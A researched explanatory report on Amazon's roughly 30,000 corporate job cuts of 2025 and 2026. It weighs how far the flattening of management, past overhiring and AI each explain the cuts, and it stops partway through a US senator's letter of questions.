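# Amazon's 16,000 corporate job cuts of January 2026 and the role of AI

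## Amazon's corporate workforce and the drive to remove management layers, 2019 to 2024

On January 28, 2026, Amazon said it would cut about 16,000 corporate jobs. Together with the roughly 14,000 cuts it had announced three months earlier, that made about 30,000, the largest corporate reduction in the company's history. Amazon was spending heavily on artificial intelligence (AI) during those months, and people inside and outside the company disagree about how much AI contributed to the cuts. In its announcements, Amazon cited an effort to reduce levels of management, which chief executive Andy Jassy began in September 2024. That effort followed several years of very fast hiring and a wave of layoffs in 2022 and 2023.

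### Who works at Amazon

Amazon's corporate employees work in office jobs, in fields such as engineering, sales, human resources and management. The company had about 1,576,000 full-time and part-time employees at the end of 2025, according to its *Form 10-K* (2026), the annual report it files with US regulators. *Amazon CEO Andy Jassy Says the 'Way to Get Ahead' at Amazon* (Shibu, 2025) puts the number of corporate employees at about 350,000. The other 1.2 million or so pack orders in warehouses, deliver parcels or staff shops. A cut of 16,000 corporate jobs equals about 1% of Amazon's total workforce but nearly 5% of its corporate workforce.

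Many of the corporate employees work for Amazon Web Services (AWS), the cloud computing business, which rents computing power, data storage and AI tools to other organizations. AWS had about 115,000 employees in early 2025, as Shibu reported in *'I Hate Bureaucracy'*. It also earns an outsized share of Amazon's profit. In 2022 AWS made an operating profit of $22.8 billion, while the other two segments, North America and International, together lost $10.6 billion.

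Amazon does not publish a breakdown of its workforce by type of job, as Kim noted in the October 2024 report *Amazon could cut 14,000 managers soon and save $3 billion a year*. Outsiders depend on occasional company statements, leaks and WARN notices, which are the advance notices of mass layoffs that US federal law and some state laws require employers to file. WARN notices cover only jobs in the United States, so they give a partial picture of a worldwide cut.

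### Hiring from 2019 to 2022

Amazon's workforce grew from 647,500 employees at the end of 2018 to 798,000 at the end of 2019, according to its fourth-quarter 2019 results. Much of the hiring was for warehouses, but the offices were growing too. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Amazon’s U.S. workforce surpasses 500,000* (2020) that Amazon had 30,000 people in tech offices outside its home city of Seattle, 50% more than a year and a half earlier.

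Amazon's workforce doubled in two years during the pandemic, to 1,608,000 at the end of 2021, and peaked at 1,622,000 the following March, according to the company's 2022 results. Amazon was also hiring corporate staff. In September 2021, two months after Jassy took over from founder Jeff Bezos, it had around 275,000 corporate and technical employees worldwide and wanted to add 55,000 more, a 20% increase, GeekWire reported. Jassy said the company needed more people to keep up with demand in retail, cloud computing and advertising.

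Amazon also increased its capital expenditure, which is money spent on long-lived assets rather than wages and other running costs. Net capital expenditure, as reported in its results, rose from $12.7 billion in 2019 to $58.3 billion in 2022. Part of the increase reflects a change in financing, since Amazon acquired a further $12.9 billion of equipment under leases in 2019 and almost none that way in 2022. Including leased equipment, the total still more than doubled. By 2026 most of the money was going to data centers, chips and power equipment.

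Amazon's total employee count has stayed between 1.5 and 1.6 million since then, but it is a poor measure of corporate jobs. It fell by 99,000 in the second quarter of 2022, months before Amazon announced that winter's corporate layoffs. Most of that drop was presumably in warehouses and delivery, where staffing changes are large enough to hide changes in corporate staffing.

### The 27,000 cuts of 2022 and 2023

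The corporate layoffs began in November 2022. In *A note from CEO Andy Jassy about role eliminations*, Jassy told staff that Amazon was eliminating positions in its devices and books businesses and had offered some human resources employees a voluntary exit. He wrote that more cuts would follow early in 2023, after managers finished their annual planning. In January, in *Update from CEO Andy Jassy on role eliminations*, he put the total at just over 18,000 roles, including November's cuts. Most were in the retail stores business and human resources. He announced the news earlier than planned because an employee had leaked it.

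On March 20, 2023, Jassy announced about 9,000 more job cuts, mostly in AWS, human resources, advertising and the video streaming service Twitch. This was Amazon's second-largest round of layoffs at the time, according to Fortune (2023). The two rounds came to 27,000 roles.

Estimates of Amazon's corporate workforce vary, so the share cut is uncertain. The 27,000 jobs were 9% of the roughly 300,000 corporate employees counted in *Amazon CEO says job cuts to exceed 18,000 roles* (Dastin and Sampath Kumar, 2023), but just under 8% of the 350,000 that later reports use. Amazon recorded $640 million in severance costs for 18,000 of these cuts (Axios, *Amazon CEO*, 2023), or about $35,000 a person.

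Jassy cited an uncertain economy and the rapid hiring of previous years throughout, and none of the three memos mentions AI. His explanation is consistent with the company's finances, as operating profit fell by about half in 2022, from $24.9 billion to $12.2 billion.

Jassy also explained why the cuts came in two parts. In the March memo, which Amazon posted on its website, he wrote that some teams had not finished their analyses in the late fall, and that he had preferred to share decisions as teams made them instead of rushing the rest. Amazon gave the same explanation almost three years later, when it announced the 16,000 cuts of January 2026. It told staff that many teams had settled their changes in October and that others "did not complete that work until now" (Amazon, 2026). Because Amazon had already split one planned reduction across several months for what it described as administrative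 reasons, the second round in January 2026 is not in itself a sign that something new, such as a leap in what AI could do, had happened since October.

### The memo of September 2024

By the fall of 2024, Jassy was describing the problem as one of structure rather than cost. In a September 16 memo to all employees about the company's culture, he wrote that Amazon, in growing so fast, had "added a lot of managers" and with them more layers. A layer is a level of managers between an employee and the chief executive. If an engineer's manager reports to a director, who reports to a vice president, who reports to Jassy, there are three layers between the engineer and Jassy.

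Jassy wrote that the extra layers had led to "pre-meetings for the pre-meetings for the decision meetings" and a longer line of managers who each felt they had to review a topic before it could move forward. The people who ran a project, he wrote, had become less willing to make recommendations because they expected someone else to decide. In remarks that HR Grapevine (2025) reported the following spring, he said that person was "three levels up." Jassy thought most of this review was wasted, since most decisions at Amazon are what the company calls two-way doors, which a team can reverse if they turn out badly.

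The memo's main measure required each organization under Jassy's senior leadership team to increase its ratio of individual contributors to managers by at least 15% by the end of March 2025. Individual contributors are employees who do the work directly and manage nobody. In the same memo, Jassy opened a "Bureaucracy Mailbox" to which any employee could send examples of needless process, and promised to read the emails himself. He also ordered corporate staff back to the office five days a week from January 2, 2025, up from three.

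The mailbox had received more than 500 emails by November 2024, and the company had acted on about 150 of them, according to Lake (2024), in *Amazon CEO Andy Jassy hates bureaucracy*. In a shareholder letter the following April, which Amazon excerpted on its website, Jassy reported almost 1,000 emails and more than 375 changes.

The office rule was much less popular. Employees who spoke to Fortune (2024) on the day of the memo thought it went against Amazon's stated aim of being the best employer. That November, Matt Garman, the head of AWS, told staff that people who did not want to work that way could find other companies (Burleigh, 2025, *Amazon CEO says he’s cutting middle managers*). Anyone who resigned over the rule left the corporate workforce without appearing in any count of job cuts.

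The memo mentions generative AI, which produces text, code or images on request, only once, in a list of newer businesses that Jassy said were developing well. He gave the hiring, not AI, as the reason to have fewer managers. Other evidence supports his explanation, including a leaked document described by Gizmodo in 2023. According to the document, AWS had advertised 24,988 openings in 2022 with approval for only 7,798.

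### What a 15% higher ratio requires

Dismissing managers is only one of several ways to meet the target. A group of 700 individual contributors and 100 managers has a ratio of 7, which a 15% increase would raise to 8.05.

If the group has to stay at 800 people, each manager and the 8.05 contributors now required per manager account for 9.05 people, so there can be about 88 managers (800 ÷ 9.05). Twelve of the 100 managers must either become individual contributors, in which case nobody loses a job, or leave and be replaced by contributors.

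If the surplus managers leave and nobody replaces them, the 700 contributors support about 87 managers (700 ÷ 8.05), so 13 must leave. The group can also reach the same ratio by keeping every manager and hiring 105 contributors.

| How the group meets the target | Contributors | Managers | Net change in jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 700 | 100 | – |
| Managers become contributors | 712 | 88 | 0 |
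| Managers leave, with no replacement | 700 | 87 | −13 |
| The group hires contributors | 805 | 100 | +105 |

If Amazon cuts no individual contributors, meeting the target therefore requires at most about 13% of managers to leave. This percentage is the same for any starting ratio, because raising the ratio by 15% means dividing the number of managers by 1.15. Amazon does not disclose how many managers it has. If its whole corporate workforce of 350,000 had the example's ratio of seven contributors per manager, it would include about 43,750 managers, and the target would account for at most about 5,700 job losses.

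If the starting ratio of contributors to managers was lower, Amazon had more managers and needed to remove more of them to meet the target. But for the target alone to require 30,000 departures, about 230,000 of its 350,000 corporate employees would have had to be managers, which is implausible because it means nearly two managers for every individual contributor. The target also gave Amazon no reason to dismiss engineers or recruiters who managed nobody, since losing them would lower the ratio it was trying to raise.

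In October 2024 the bank Morgan Stanley estimated that the order could eliminate 13,834 manager roles, as Kim reported. The bank assumed that 7% of Amazon's employees, or 105,770 people, were managers, and cut that number to 91,936. This is the 13% reduction that results if managers leave and nobody replaces them. The savings would be $2.1 billion to $3.6 billion in 2025, which is about nine months of cost at the $200,000 to $350,000 a year that the bank assumed for each manager. But the bank applied its 7% guess to the entire workforce, including warehouses, so the estimate is of little use for judging corporate roles. The timing also does not support reading it as a forecast of the 14,000 corporate job cuts that Amazon made in October 2025, although the numbers are close.

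### How Amazon met the target

Amazon's public position was that it did not need to dismiss many people. A spokesperson told Lake in November 2024 that the company wanted fewer layers, not necessarily fewer managers, and was looking at larger teams and other roles for managers. This was softer than the memo, where Jassy had written that Amazon would remove layers by having fewer managers. A company can reduce its number of managers without removing layers. For example, merging two small teams under one boss raises the ratio of employees to managers, but everyone on the merged team may still have as many levels above them as before.

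In January 2025, Shibu described leaked guidelines for the AWS sales organization that called for each manager to have at least eight direct reports, up from the six that Bezos had required in 2017. The organization would pause hiring new managers, having hired more of them than entry-level staff in recent years. Some managers would move down to individual contributor jobs with a lower pay range, and two AWS employees said this had already happened to several people. Amazon did not confirm the guidelines.

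Management specialists Lake interviewed had doubts about this approach. Moshe Cohen of Boston University warned that too little management produces poor coordination and too little attention to team members. Loren Margolis of Stony Brook University thought a company that removed middle managers could lose knowledge it needed, and advised against removing them merely to reduce red tape.

By early March 2025, Jassy was saying that Amazon had already exceeded the target. The company confirmed this later that month and added that there were "a number of ways to achieve that increase without eliminating roles." Shibu found that Amazon had mostly combined teams and moved managers down a level. Layoffs that winter were small, affecting about 200 people in the North American stores business and dozens in communications and sustainability.

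Amazon had therefore reached its 15% target without mass layoffs, about seven months before it cut the first 14,000 corporate roles. The company still described those cuts as a continuation of the work that began with the memo. This is broadly plausible, because Jassy never treated 15% as the final goal. He told employees at a meeting in March 2025 that building "a giant team and fiefdom" was not the way to get ahead at Amazon, and he kept saying he wanted a flatter organization.

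## Andy Jassy's forecast of June 2025 that AI would shrink the corporate workforce

On June 17, 2025, Jassy wrote in a companywide email that generative AI would make Amazon more efficient, so it would need fewer corporate employees. The email, which Amazon also posted on its website, did not announce any layoffs.

### The argument of the memo

Jassy began by describing how Amazon was already using AI. Tens of millions of customers were using its AI shopping assistant, nearly half a million independent sellers were using AI tools to write product pages or get advice, and more than 50,000 advertisers had used its AI tools in the first quarter of 2025. Amazon also used AI to help place inventory, forecast demand and make warehouse robots more efficient. It had over 1,000 generative AI services and applications built or in progress, which Jassy called a small fraction of what it would eventually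 have.

Jassy next discussed AI agents, which he described as software that uses AI to perform tasks for users or other systems. He said they would search the web and summarize the results, write code, translate, and find anomalies in data. He expected billions of them, in every company and field, though he acknowledged that many did not exist yet. Employees would then spend less time on rote work and more on inventing things for customers.

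Jassy also wrote that AI would be "a substantial catalyst" for the campaign he had begun in 2024 to make Amazon operate like "the world's largest start-up," with lean teams. This makes later cuts harder to interpret, because removing a layer of managers and handing work to AI agents would both fit what he had told employees to expect.

Jassy concluded that Amazon would need fewer people in some of its current jobs and more in other types of jobs. He said the net effect was "hard to know exactly," but he expected AI to "reduce our total corporate workforce" over the next few years.

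The memo offers little support for this conclusion. Most of its examples are products for customers, and most of the internal ones concern warehouses. None describes an office team that does the same work with fewer people. Jassy also did not explain why he expected the job losses to outnumber the new jobs. If agents let each employee do more, Amazon could keep the same staff and produce more, and much of the memo is about inventing faster. Still, office workers do coding, research and translation, so it was reasonable to expect some effect on their jobs.

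### What Jassy predicted and what he left open

Jassy predicted that efficiency gains from using AI would reduce Amazon's total corporate workforce. He gave only a loose timeframe and no number, so a net loss of 1,000 jobs by 2028 would fit the forecast as well as a loss of 100,000. He also did not say which jobs would go.

He also left open whether the reduction would come through layoffs or slower hiring. According to *Amazon’s CEO says the AI takeover is coming*, in the newsletter Morning Brew, Amazon insiders told the Wall Street Journal that layoffs were possible but that much of the reduction would probably come from slower hiring. That would have been realistic. If 5% of 350,000 corporate employees resigned or retired each year and Amazon replaced none of them, the workforce would shrink by 17,500 in the first year and by more than 30,000 within two years, without layoffs. If it replaced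 half of them, the same reduction would take about twice as long.

Morning Brew also noted that Amazon had recently told some employees to move closer to their teams, and that companies commonly use such orders to speed up resignations. Amazon could therefore shrink its workforce partly through departures that look voluntary.

A smaller corporate workforce would not by itself confirm the forecast, because Jassy decides how many people Amazon employs and could reduce that number for reasons unrelated to AI. Whether AI caused the decline is harder to test. Good evidence would be a decline concentrated in jobs where AI agents had taken over much of the work, while the amount of work stayed level or grew. The evidence would also need to show that Amazon had not moved the work to contractors.

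Jassy's forecast would be wrong if Amazon's corporate workforce were the same size or larger after several years. It would be wrong about the cause if the job losses fell mainly on managers and discontinued businesses, while teams that used AI agents heavily kept their staff.

Amazon does not publish the figures needed for any of these tests. The usual count of 350,000 corporate employees dates from early 2023, in the middle of the 27,000 job cuts, and it is unclear how many of those cuts the count already reflects. GeekWire pointed out that Amazon had not updated it by the time of the memo. The size of the corporate workforce when Jassy made the forecast is therefore uncertain by thousands of jobs.

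Layoff announcements are an imperfect substitute because they leave out hiring. In 2026, Platformer's *The CEO of AWS on why Amazon is hiring 11,000 interns* reported about 30,000 corporate job cuts since the previous October and plans to hire 11,000 interns and new graduates that year. The cuts alone therefore do not give the net change, and subtracting the planned hires would not give it either, because interns are temporary.

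The announcements do not establish why Amazon cut the jobs. Bloomberg Government's *Amazon to Cut 14,000 Jobs as Jassy Looks to Ease Bureaucracy* (2025) linked the first 14,000 cuts, in October 2025, to both the June forecast and Jassy's campaign against bureaucracy. Jassy attributed them to culture.

### What the memo asked of employees, and how they responded

Jassy told employees to be curious about AI, attend workshops and trainings, and experiment with it whenever they could. He also told them to work out in team brainstorms "how to get more done with scrappier teams." He recalled joining Amazon in 1997 as an assistant product manager, when teams were leaner and he could have a substantial impact.

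In the memo, Jassy wrote that employees who embraced AI would be "well-positioned to have high impact," but he did not promise that they would keep their jobs. He also did not offer transfers to people whose work AI agents might take over, or name the growing types of jobs they could retrain for.

Many of the responses on Amazon's internal Slack were hostile. Quartz's *Amazon faces worker backlash over CEO's AI remarks* summarized messages that Business Insider had seen. One employee wrote sarcastically that there was "nothing more motivating on a Tuesday" than learning that AI would replace your job. Another credited Jassy with at least having "said the quiet part out loud." Some asked why the reductions seemed aimed at ordinary staff, and one asked whether there would also be fewer senior vice presidents. A few thought AI could replace middle managers without anyone noticing.

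Other employees objected that Amazon was choosing to use AI to cut staff when it could have used it to help existing teams do more. One called the plan the antithesis of "Think Big," one of the company's official leadership principles. Their objection points to the same gap in the memo, which never explains why saving time should lead to fewer people instead of more output. A few Slack messages don't show what 350,000 people thought, however, and annoyed employees may be more likely to post.

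Jassy wrote that agents would make jobs "even more exciting and fun." CBS News' *Amazon CEO says AI agents will soon reduce company's corporate workforce* contrasted this with recent New York Times interviews in which Amazon software engineers said the company was pushing them to use AI to meet higher output goals, and that their work had become more routine and much faster paced. If their experience was typical, Amazon was already getting more output from its engineers before the memo.

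### Jassy's explanations that summer

On June 30, CNBC's Jim Cramer read Jassy the passage about needing fewer people in some jobs and asked him to be more specific. According to the transcript in Haute Lifestyle's *Amazon CEO Andy Jassy Speaks with CNBC's Jim Cramer on "Mad Money"*, Jassy listed kinds of work: coding, research, analytics, anomaly detection, adapting content into other languages and, over time, spreadsheets. He said companies could either embrace a technology like AI and shape it, or "wish it away" and end up chasing it. He also said there would be fewer people in jobs that AI started to automate, but that Amazon would hire more people in AI and robotics.

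In the interview, Jassy gave no number or date and did not repeat the memo's most newsworthy claim, that the total corporate workforce would fall. Press coverage mostly added that claim. *Amazon CEO Andy Jassy says AI will probably mean fewer jobs* (Edwards, 2025) placed the interview next to the memo's forecast and the 27,000 earlier cuts. ITPro's *'Lean into it'* noted that Amazon had not linked those cuts to AI.

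On Amazon's July 31 earnings call, Citi analyst Ron Josey brought up the June memo and asked how the company was adopting generative AI internally. Jassy replied that the memo was "just really being clear with the team" that Amazon would embrace the technology, according to the *Earnings call transcript* published by Investing.com. He thought AI would affect every area of work he could name, including finance and customer service. He said the tools were primarily a way to invent more quickly and would make employees' jobs "much more enjoyable" by removing rote tasks.

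Lichtenberg (2025), in *Andy Jassy says Amazon has chosen to 'embrace' AI*, noted a change in tone since June. The emphasis had changed, but Josey had asked about efficiency and speed, so Jassy's silence on headcount does not mean that he had withdrawn the forecast. He repeated a version of it in 2026, telling CNBC that many jobs would need fewer people, according to The Daily Star's *AI will replace some jobs but create new ones, Amazon CEO says*.

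### Whether the memo was also for investors

Amazon would not say what had prompted the memo. On the day it came out, Del Rey (2025) considered several possible motives in *Andy Jassy is the perfect Amazon CEO*. Jassy may have wanted to push parts of the company that were resisting AI, or to get Amazon into news coverage that often featured its competitors. He may have been signaling to Wall Street that the company's heavy spending on AI would eventually reduce its costs. Del Rey thought it less likely that the memo was cover for layoffs that had little to do with AI.

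Jassy's statements to shareholders that spring give some support to the investor reading. Del Rey noted that the April shareholder letter listed "cost avoidance and productivity" among the effects of generative AI, and Lichtenberg reported that Jassy had promised investors AI would eventually make them "very happy". Amazon also needed to justify its capital expenditure, which reached $31.4 billion in the second quarter of 2025 and which the company expected to continue at about that rate for the rest of the year.

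Amazon's publication of the memo is weaker evidence, because after the leak of January 2023 Jassy had good reason to assume that any email to the whole company would become public.

If Jassy was trying to win over investors, the memo was an odd way to do it, because it contains no estimate of savings. On the July call, an analyst gave him an opening to describe the financial benefits of using AI internally, and he talked about invention and more enjoyable work. Brian Nowak of Morgan Stanley also asked about a view on Wall Street that AWS was falling behind in generative AI, a problem that having fewer office workers would not have fixed. Del Rey (2025) described Jassy's long answer in *Amazon CEO Andy Jassy unleashed a meticulous 8-minute defense of AWS' standing*.

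Amazon's share price is weak evidence of Jassy's intentions. The shares were down 0.4% on the afternoon of the memo, according to CBS News, too small a move to attribute to one email. They fell roughly 7% after the July results, when, according to Lichtenberg, investors were worried about trade and Amazon's long-term spending plans. Lower payroll costs could have eased the second worry, so it is more notable that Jassy did not mention them. He probably knew that investors would read the memo, but there is little evidence that he wrote it mainly for them.

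### Similar forecasts by other chief executives

By the summer of 2025, other executives were making similar predictions, some of much larger cuts. Day and Soper (2025), in *Amazon’s Jassy says AI will reduce company’s corporate ranks*, compared the memo with a warning about entry-level office jobs from Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic. Cutter and Zimmerman (2025), in *CEOs Start Saying Quiet Part Out Loud*, collected forecasts from Jim Farley of Ford and Marianne Lake, head of consumer and community banking at JPMorgan Chase.

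| Executive | Jobs covered | Possible reduction | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jassy, Amazon | Amazon's corporate workforce | No figure | Next few years |
| Lake, JPMorgan Chase | Operations staff in her business | 10% | Coming years |
| Farley, Ford | All US white-collar workers | Half | No date |
| Amodei, Anthropic | Entry-level white-collar jobs | Half | Next five years |

Jassy and Lake were describing workforces they run, so their forecasts are closer to statements of intent than those of Amodei and Farley, who were making predictions about the whole economy. Some companies had already turned such expectations into hiring rules. Day and Soper reported that the e-commerce company Shopify required teams requesting new staff to explain why AI could not do the job, and that the language-learning company Duolingo planned to gradually stop using contractors for work AI could handle.

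Amodei and Jassy also run companies that sell AI. AWS offers other businesses tools for building agents, so a prediction that agents would reduce Amazon's own need for office workers also advertises those tools. This gives Jassy a commercial reason to make the prediction publicly, though it doesn't make the prediction false. The stigma of making such predictions was also fading. By that November, Colvin (2025) thought the wave of layoff announcements reflected a change in what big companies considered acceptable, "even virtuous," to say publicly.

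## The first 14,000 cuts, October 2025

On October 28, 2025, four months after Jassy's forecast, Amazon announced about 14,000 corporate job cuts and signaled that more would follow in 2026. Beth Galetti, the head of human resources, mentioned AI in the announcement. Two days later, Jassy told investors that AI was not really the reason for the cuts.

### Reports before the announcement

The news began to leak two weeks earlier. On October 14, Del Rey (2025) reported in *Amazon is planning a new wave of layoffs, sources say* that Amazon was preparing to cut up to 15% of its human resources staff. The division had more than 10,000 employees worldwide, including a large recruiting team, so the full 15% would be more than 1,500 people. Del Rey's sources also expected layoffs elsewhere in the consumer business, but the total and the date were still unknown.

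Amazon already shed office staff routinely. Its executives regularly give managers a percentage goal for "unregretted attrition," meaning departures the company does not mind, whether people resign, are managed out or are laid off. Del Rey's sources said people inside Amazon were discussing the new cuts differently from this routine attrition.

On October 27, Reuters reported that Amazon would cut as many as 30,000 corporate jobs, beginning the next day, to reduce expenses and make up for overhiring during the pandemic. The report, which The Philadelphia Inquirer published as *Amazon targets as many as 30,000 corporate jobs, say sources* (2025), cited three people familiar with the matter. The cuts would affect nearly 9% of Amazon's 350,000 corporate employees. Managers of the affected teams had spent that Monday in training on how to talk to their staff.

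Reuters expected cuts in human resources, devices and operations, among other divisions. Bloomberg's *Amazon Plans to Cut Corporate Jobs Across Core Departments* (2025) added logistics, payments, video games and cloud computing, citing its own sources. Bloomberg took the 30,000 figure from Reuters, so its story does not independently confirm it. Amazon declined to comment to Reuters.

### Galetti's memo of October 28

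Early the next morning, Galetti wrote to the personal email addresses of employees who were losing their jobs, telling them they were "no longer required to perform work on Amazon's behalf," according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Amazon will cut about 14,000 corporate jobs in AI push* (2025), another Reuters report. They would stay employed for a non-working period, and most would have 90 days to look for another job at Amazon.

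Galetti also wrote a memo to the whole company, which Amazon posted on its website. She announced an overall reduction of about 14,000 corporate roles, which *Amazon is pushing out thousands of workers into a job market* (Chapman, 2025) estimates was about 4% of the corporate workforce. She wrote that Amazon would cut jobs in some areas and hire in others, so the 14,000 may be a net figure, in which case more than 14,000 people lost their jobs. News reports generally treated 14,000 as the number of layoffs.

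Most of the memo is about layers, bureaucracy and ownership, by which Amazon means employees' responsibility for their own decisions. AI comes up near the end, where Galetti anticipated being asked why Amazon was cutting jobs when it was doing well. She wrote that the world was changing quickly and that AI, "the most transformative technology we've seen since the Internet," was helping companies innovate much faster, so Amazon needed to be leaner to keep up. She did not name any task that AI had taken over from the people losing their jobs.

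Galetti's warning about 2026 is more closely connected to automation. She wrote that Amazon would keep hiring in important areas while finding "additional places we can remove layers" and making efficiency gains, and she referred to what Jassy had said earlier that year. In June, Jassy had used the phrase "efficiency gains" for the savings from AI that would shrink the workforce. If Galetti meant the same thing, she was linking future cuts to AI doing some of the work, though she made no such link for the October cuts.

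Some press coverage went further than the memo. Axios' *Seattle braces as Amazon cuts 2,300 jobs locally* (2025) described the cuts as partly a response to automation and AI, citing Galetti. Amazon rejected that reading before Jassy spoke. The Daily Beast reported that a spokesperson said AI was not the reason for the vast majority of the reductions, which leaves open the possibility that it was the reason for some.

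### Jassy's answer on the earnings call

Amazon reported its quarterly results on October 30. Revenue rose 13% to $180.2 billion and AWS grew at its fastest rate since 2022, GeekWire reported, though the company also recorded a $1.8 billion severance charge. On the earnings call, Evercore ISI analyst Mark Mahaney asked whether AI was making Amazon efficient enough to keep its headcount roughly flat.

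Jassy replied that the cuts were "not really financially driven" and "not even really AI-driven, not right now, at least," according to the transcript from Amazon (2025). He attributed them to culture, repeating the argument of his 2024 memo that fast growth had left Amazon with many more people and layers, which could weaken the sense of ownership among employees doing the actual work and slow the company down.

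So Jassy used "culture" to mean how Amazon organizes work and makes decisions. He said nothing about whether the departing employees suited the company, though Quiroz-Gutierrez, in *CEO Andy Jassy says Amazon’s 14,000 layoffs weren’t about cutting costs*, took him to mean that they were a poor cultural fit.

Jassy also did not answer much of Mahaney's question about future headcount. He explained that week's layoffs and promised a lean, flat and fast company, but did not say whether it would employ fewer people in a year. His only hint that AI might matter more later was the phrase "not right now, at least".

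There is some reason to believe Jassy's denial. The economist Ernie Tedeschi told Axios that companies are under a lot of pressure to tell investors they are adopting AI (*Amazon CEO says layoffs aren't about AI*, 2025). Mahaney had given Jassy an easy chance to present the layoffs as a benefit of AI, and he turned it down. But Jassy had a reason to play down AI, because his June memo had angered employees and 14,000 of their colleagues had just lost their jobs.

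### Whether the memo and the answer contradict each other

Some of the coverage treated Jassy's answer as a change of story. Gizmodo, for example, described him as quick to downplay any connection to AI. The two statements differ mainly in emphasis:

| Subject | Galetti, October 28 | Jassy, October 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Main reason for the cuts | Fewer layers, less bureaucracy, more ownership | Culture, after growth that added people and layers |
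| AI | Companies can innovate faster, so Amazon must be leaner | Not the driver for now, but technological change makes speed important |
| Money | Shift resources to the "biggest bets" | "Not really financially driven" |
| Headcount | More cuts and some hiring in 2026 | No forecast |

Galetti's and Jassy's statements about AI can be reconciled, because AI could lead to layoffs in two ways. It could replace employees by doing their work, or it could speed up competition, so that Amazon wanted a smaller organization that made decisions faster, even if AI had not taken over anyone's work. Galetti gave the second reason. Jassy's denial makes most sense as a rejection of the first, since he ended the same answer by saying that the "technology transformation happening right now" made it important to be lean and flat.

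The second reason is much harder to test. Almost any layoff could help a company move faster, and Galetti did not explain why faster innovation required 14,000 fewer people. Amazon could also have cut jobs early because it expected AI to take over some of the work later. That would fit Jassy's forecast, and neither statement rules it out.

The statements about money are harder to reconcile. Galetti wrote that the reductions would help shift resources to Amazon's most important investments, and the Reuters sources had described an effort to cut expenses. KUOW's *Amazon cuts over 2,300 jobs in Washington* explicitly connected the savings to AI, saying that a smaller payroll would free up money for data centers. Jassy may have meant only that Amazon was not short of cash, which its results supported. But a profitable company that moves money from salaries to other investments still has a financial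 motive, so his answer on this point was at best incomplete.

### Which jobs Amazon cut

Employees told Reuters that the layoffs affected devices, advertising, Prime Video, human resources and AWS. The most detailed evidence is a filing in Washington, Amazon's home state, covering 2,303 jobs, about 16% of the 14,000. Roughly 1,800 of those jobs were in Seattle, according to Axios, including 361 in one office building, and 116 belonged to remote workers.

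GeekWire reported that software engineers were the largest group, with more than 600 jobs cut, and that more than 500 people had manager-level titles. The cuts also included designers, recruiters, program and product managers, and staff in human resources, marketing, advertising and legal work. GeekWire later compared the October cuts with the January 2026 list for Washington and found that the October round had affected corporate support and commercial jobs more. The legal, tax and advertising sales positions cut in October were largely absent from the January list.

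The filing partly supports Jassy's explanation. Managers held about 22% of the Washington jobs that Amazon cut. If the corporate workforce had seven individual contributors per manager, as in the earlier example, managers would make up 12.5% of it, and the layoffs would have hit them at nearly twice the rate of other employees. That is consistent with an effort to remove management layers, although some people with "manager" in their title may run projects and supervise nobody.

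But most of the people who lost their jobs in Washington were not managers, which also contradicts Quiroz-Gutierrez's claim that the layoffs mostly affected middle managers. If the Washington proportions held for all 14,000 cuts, Amazon would have lost about 3,000 managers and 11,000 other employees. That would raise a ratio of 7 contributors per manager to about 7.25, an increase of less than 4%. Amazon had already achieved its 15% increase by March without mass layoffs. If its main aim was to have fewer managers per employee, the layoffs were an inefficient way to do it.

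Jassy also said that Amazon had ended up with too many people, which could account for the other 11,000 cuts. This is close to the overhiring that the Reuters sources described. Amazon's corporate headcount tripled between 2017 and 2022, according to figures from The Information that GeekWire cited.

The cuts in human resources may have a similar explanation, since a company that plans to hire more slowly needs fewer recruiters, with or without AI. If the division lost the full 15% that Del Rey reported, it accounted for roughly a tenth of all the cuts, although it had only about 3% of the corporate workforce.

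Video games are the clearest case of Amazon dropping a line of work. Bloomberg reported in *Amazon Makes ‘Significant’ Cuts in Video-Game Division* (2025) that Steve Boom, the vice president in charge of audio, Twitch and games, had announced "significant role reductions" at studios in Irvine and San Diego and in the central publishing team. Amazon did not say how many jobs this involved. Boom wrote in his memo, quoted by PC Gamer, that the company was halting much of its own big-budget game development, especially of massively multiplayer online games. It continued to work with outside studios on a Tomb Raider game and a driving game. These employees lost their jobs because Amazon wanted to make fewer big-budget games of its own, which has little to do with removing layers of management or with AI doing their work.

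AI is most plausible as a cause of the software engineers' layoffs, because Jassy had expected coding to be among the first tasks it would take over. GeekWire pointed out that Amazon had launched its own AI coding tool, Kiro, in July. Engineers held about a quarter of the Washington jobs that Amazon cut, but this is weak evidence by itself. If they also made up a quarter of its corporate staff there, the layoffs did not single them out.

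Amazon also cut people who worked on advanced technical products. CRN's *Amazon Layoffs Hit Managers, Software Engineers, Scientists And Recruiters* quoted an applied scientist who said their visual search group, which built the image search tool Amazon Lens, was "deeply affected." Experienced employees also lost their jobs, including a principal designer who had been at Amazon for almost ten years. These accounts come from LinkedIn posts, so they show the range of jobs cut but not how many of each.

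### Why there was a second round

The October total was less than half the number Reuters had reported. Reuters maintained that the 14,000 cuts were part of a plan for up to 30,000, but could not determine how long the plan would take.

The following January, Bloomberg's *Amazon Gears Up to Ax Thousands More Corporate Employees* (2026) cited people briefed on the situation who said Amazon had let managers choose between making their cuts in October and waiting until the new year. At about the same time, FOX 13 Seattle's *Amazon to cut thousands of jobs in sweeping corporate layoffs* (2026) reported that two Reuters sources expected a second round about as large as the first, toward an overall target of about 30,000 that could still change. Days later, Amazon announced 16,000 more cuts, bringing the total to 30,000.

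Bloomberg's account fits Amazon's statement in January that some teams had not finished their planning until then, and the Reuters figure from October, which proved accurate. Together they suggest that Amazon had settled the approximate size of the reduction before the first round, and that the second round was mostly the delayed part of the same plan.

If so, improvements in AI between the two rounds cannot explain the size of the second. They could still have influenced which jobs Amazon cut, because managers who waited had longer to choose. Jassy's October 30 explanation should also apply to much of the second round.

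If Bloomberg's sources were right, some managers already knew in October that they would be cutting jobs after the new year, while their staff had only the general warning in Galetti's memo. She had written of "finding" more places to remove layers in 2026, which suggested that Amazon had yet to look for them.

Amazon said in its Washington filing, which CRN quoted, that employees cut in the first round would leave on nine dates between January 26 and May 26, 2026. The first of them were due to leave two days before Amazon announced the second round.

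### Senator Gallego's letter

By late October, two senators had asked Amazon why it was cutting jobs while employing more foreign workers on H-1B skilled-worker visas than any other US company. On December 1, Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to Jassy about the 14,000 cuts and reports that the total might reach 30,000. He noted that Jassy had urged employees to learn about AI but had not firmly committed Amazon to retaining or retraining those AI might displace (Office of Senator Ruben Gallego, 2025).

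Gallego asked five sets of questions and wanted written answers by December 15:

- What had driven the decision, and how many jobs Amazon was cutting in each state, business unit and job category.
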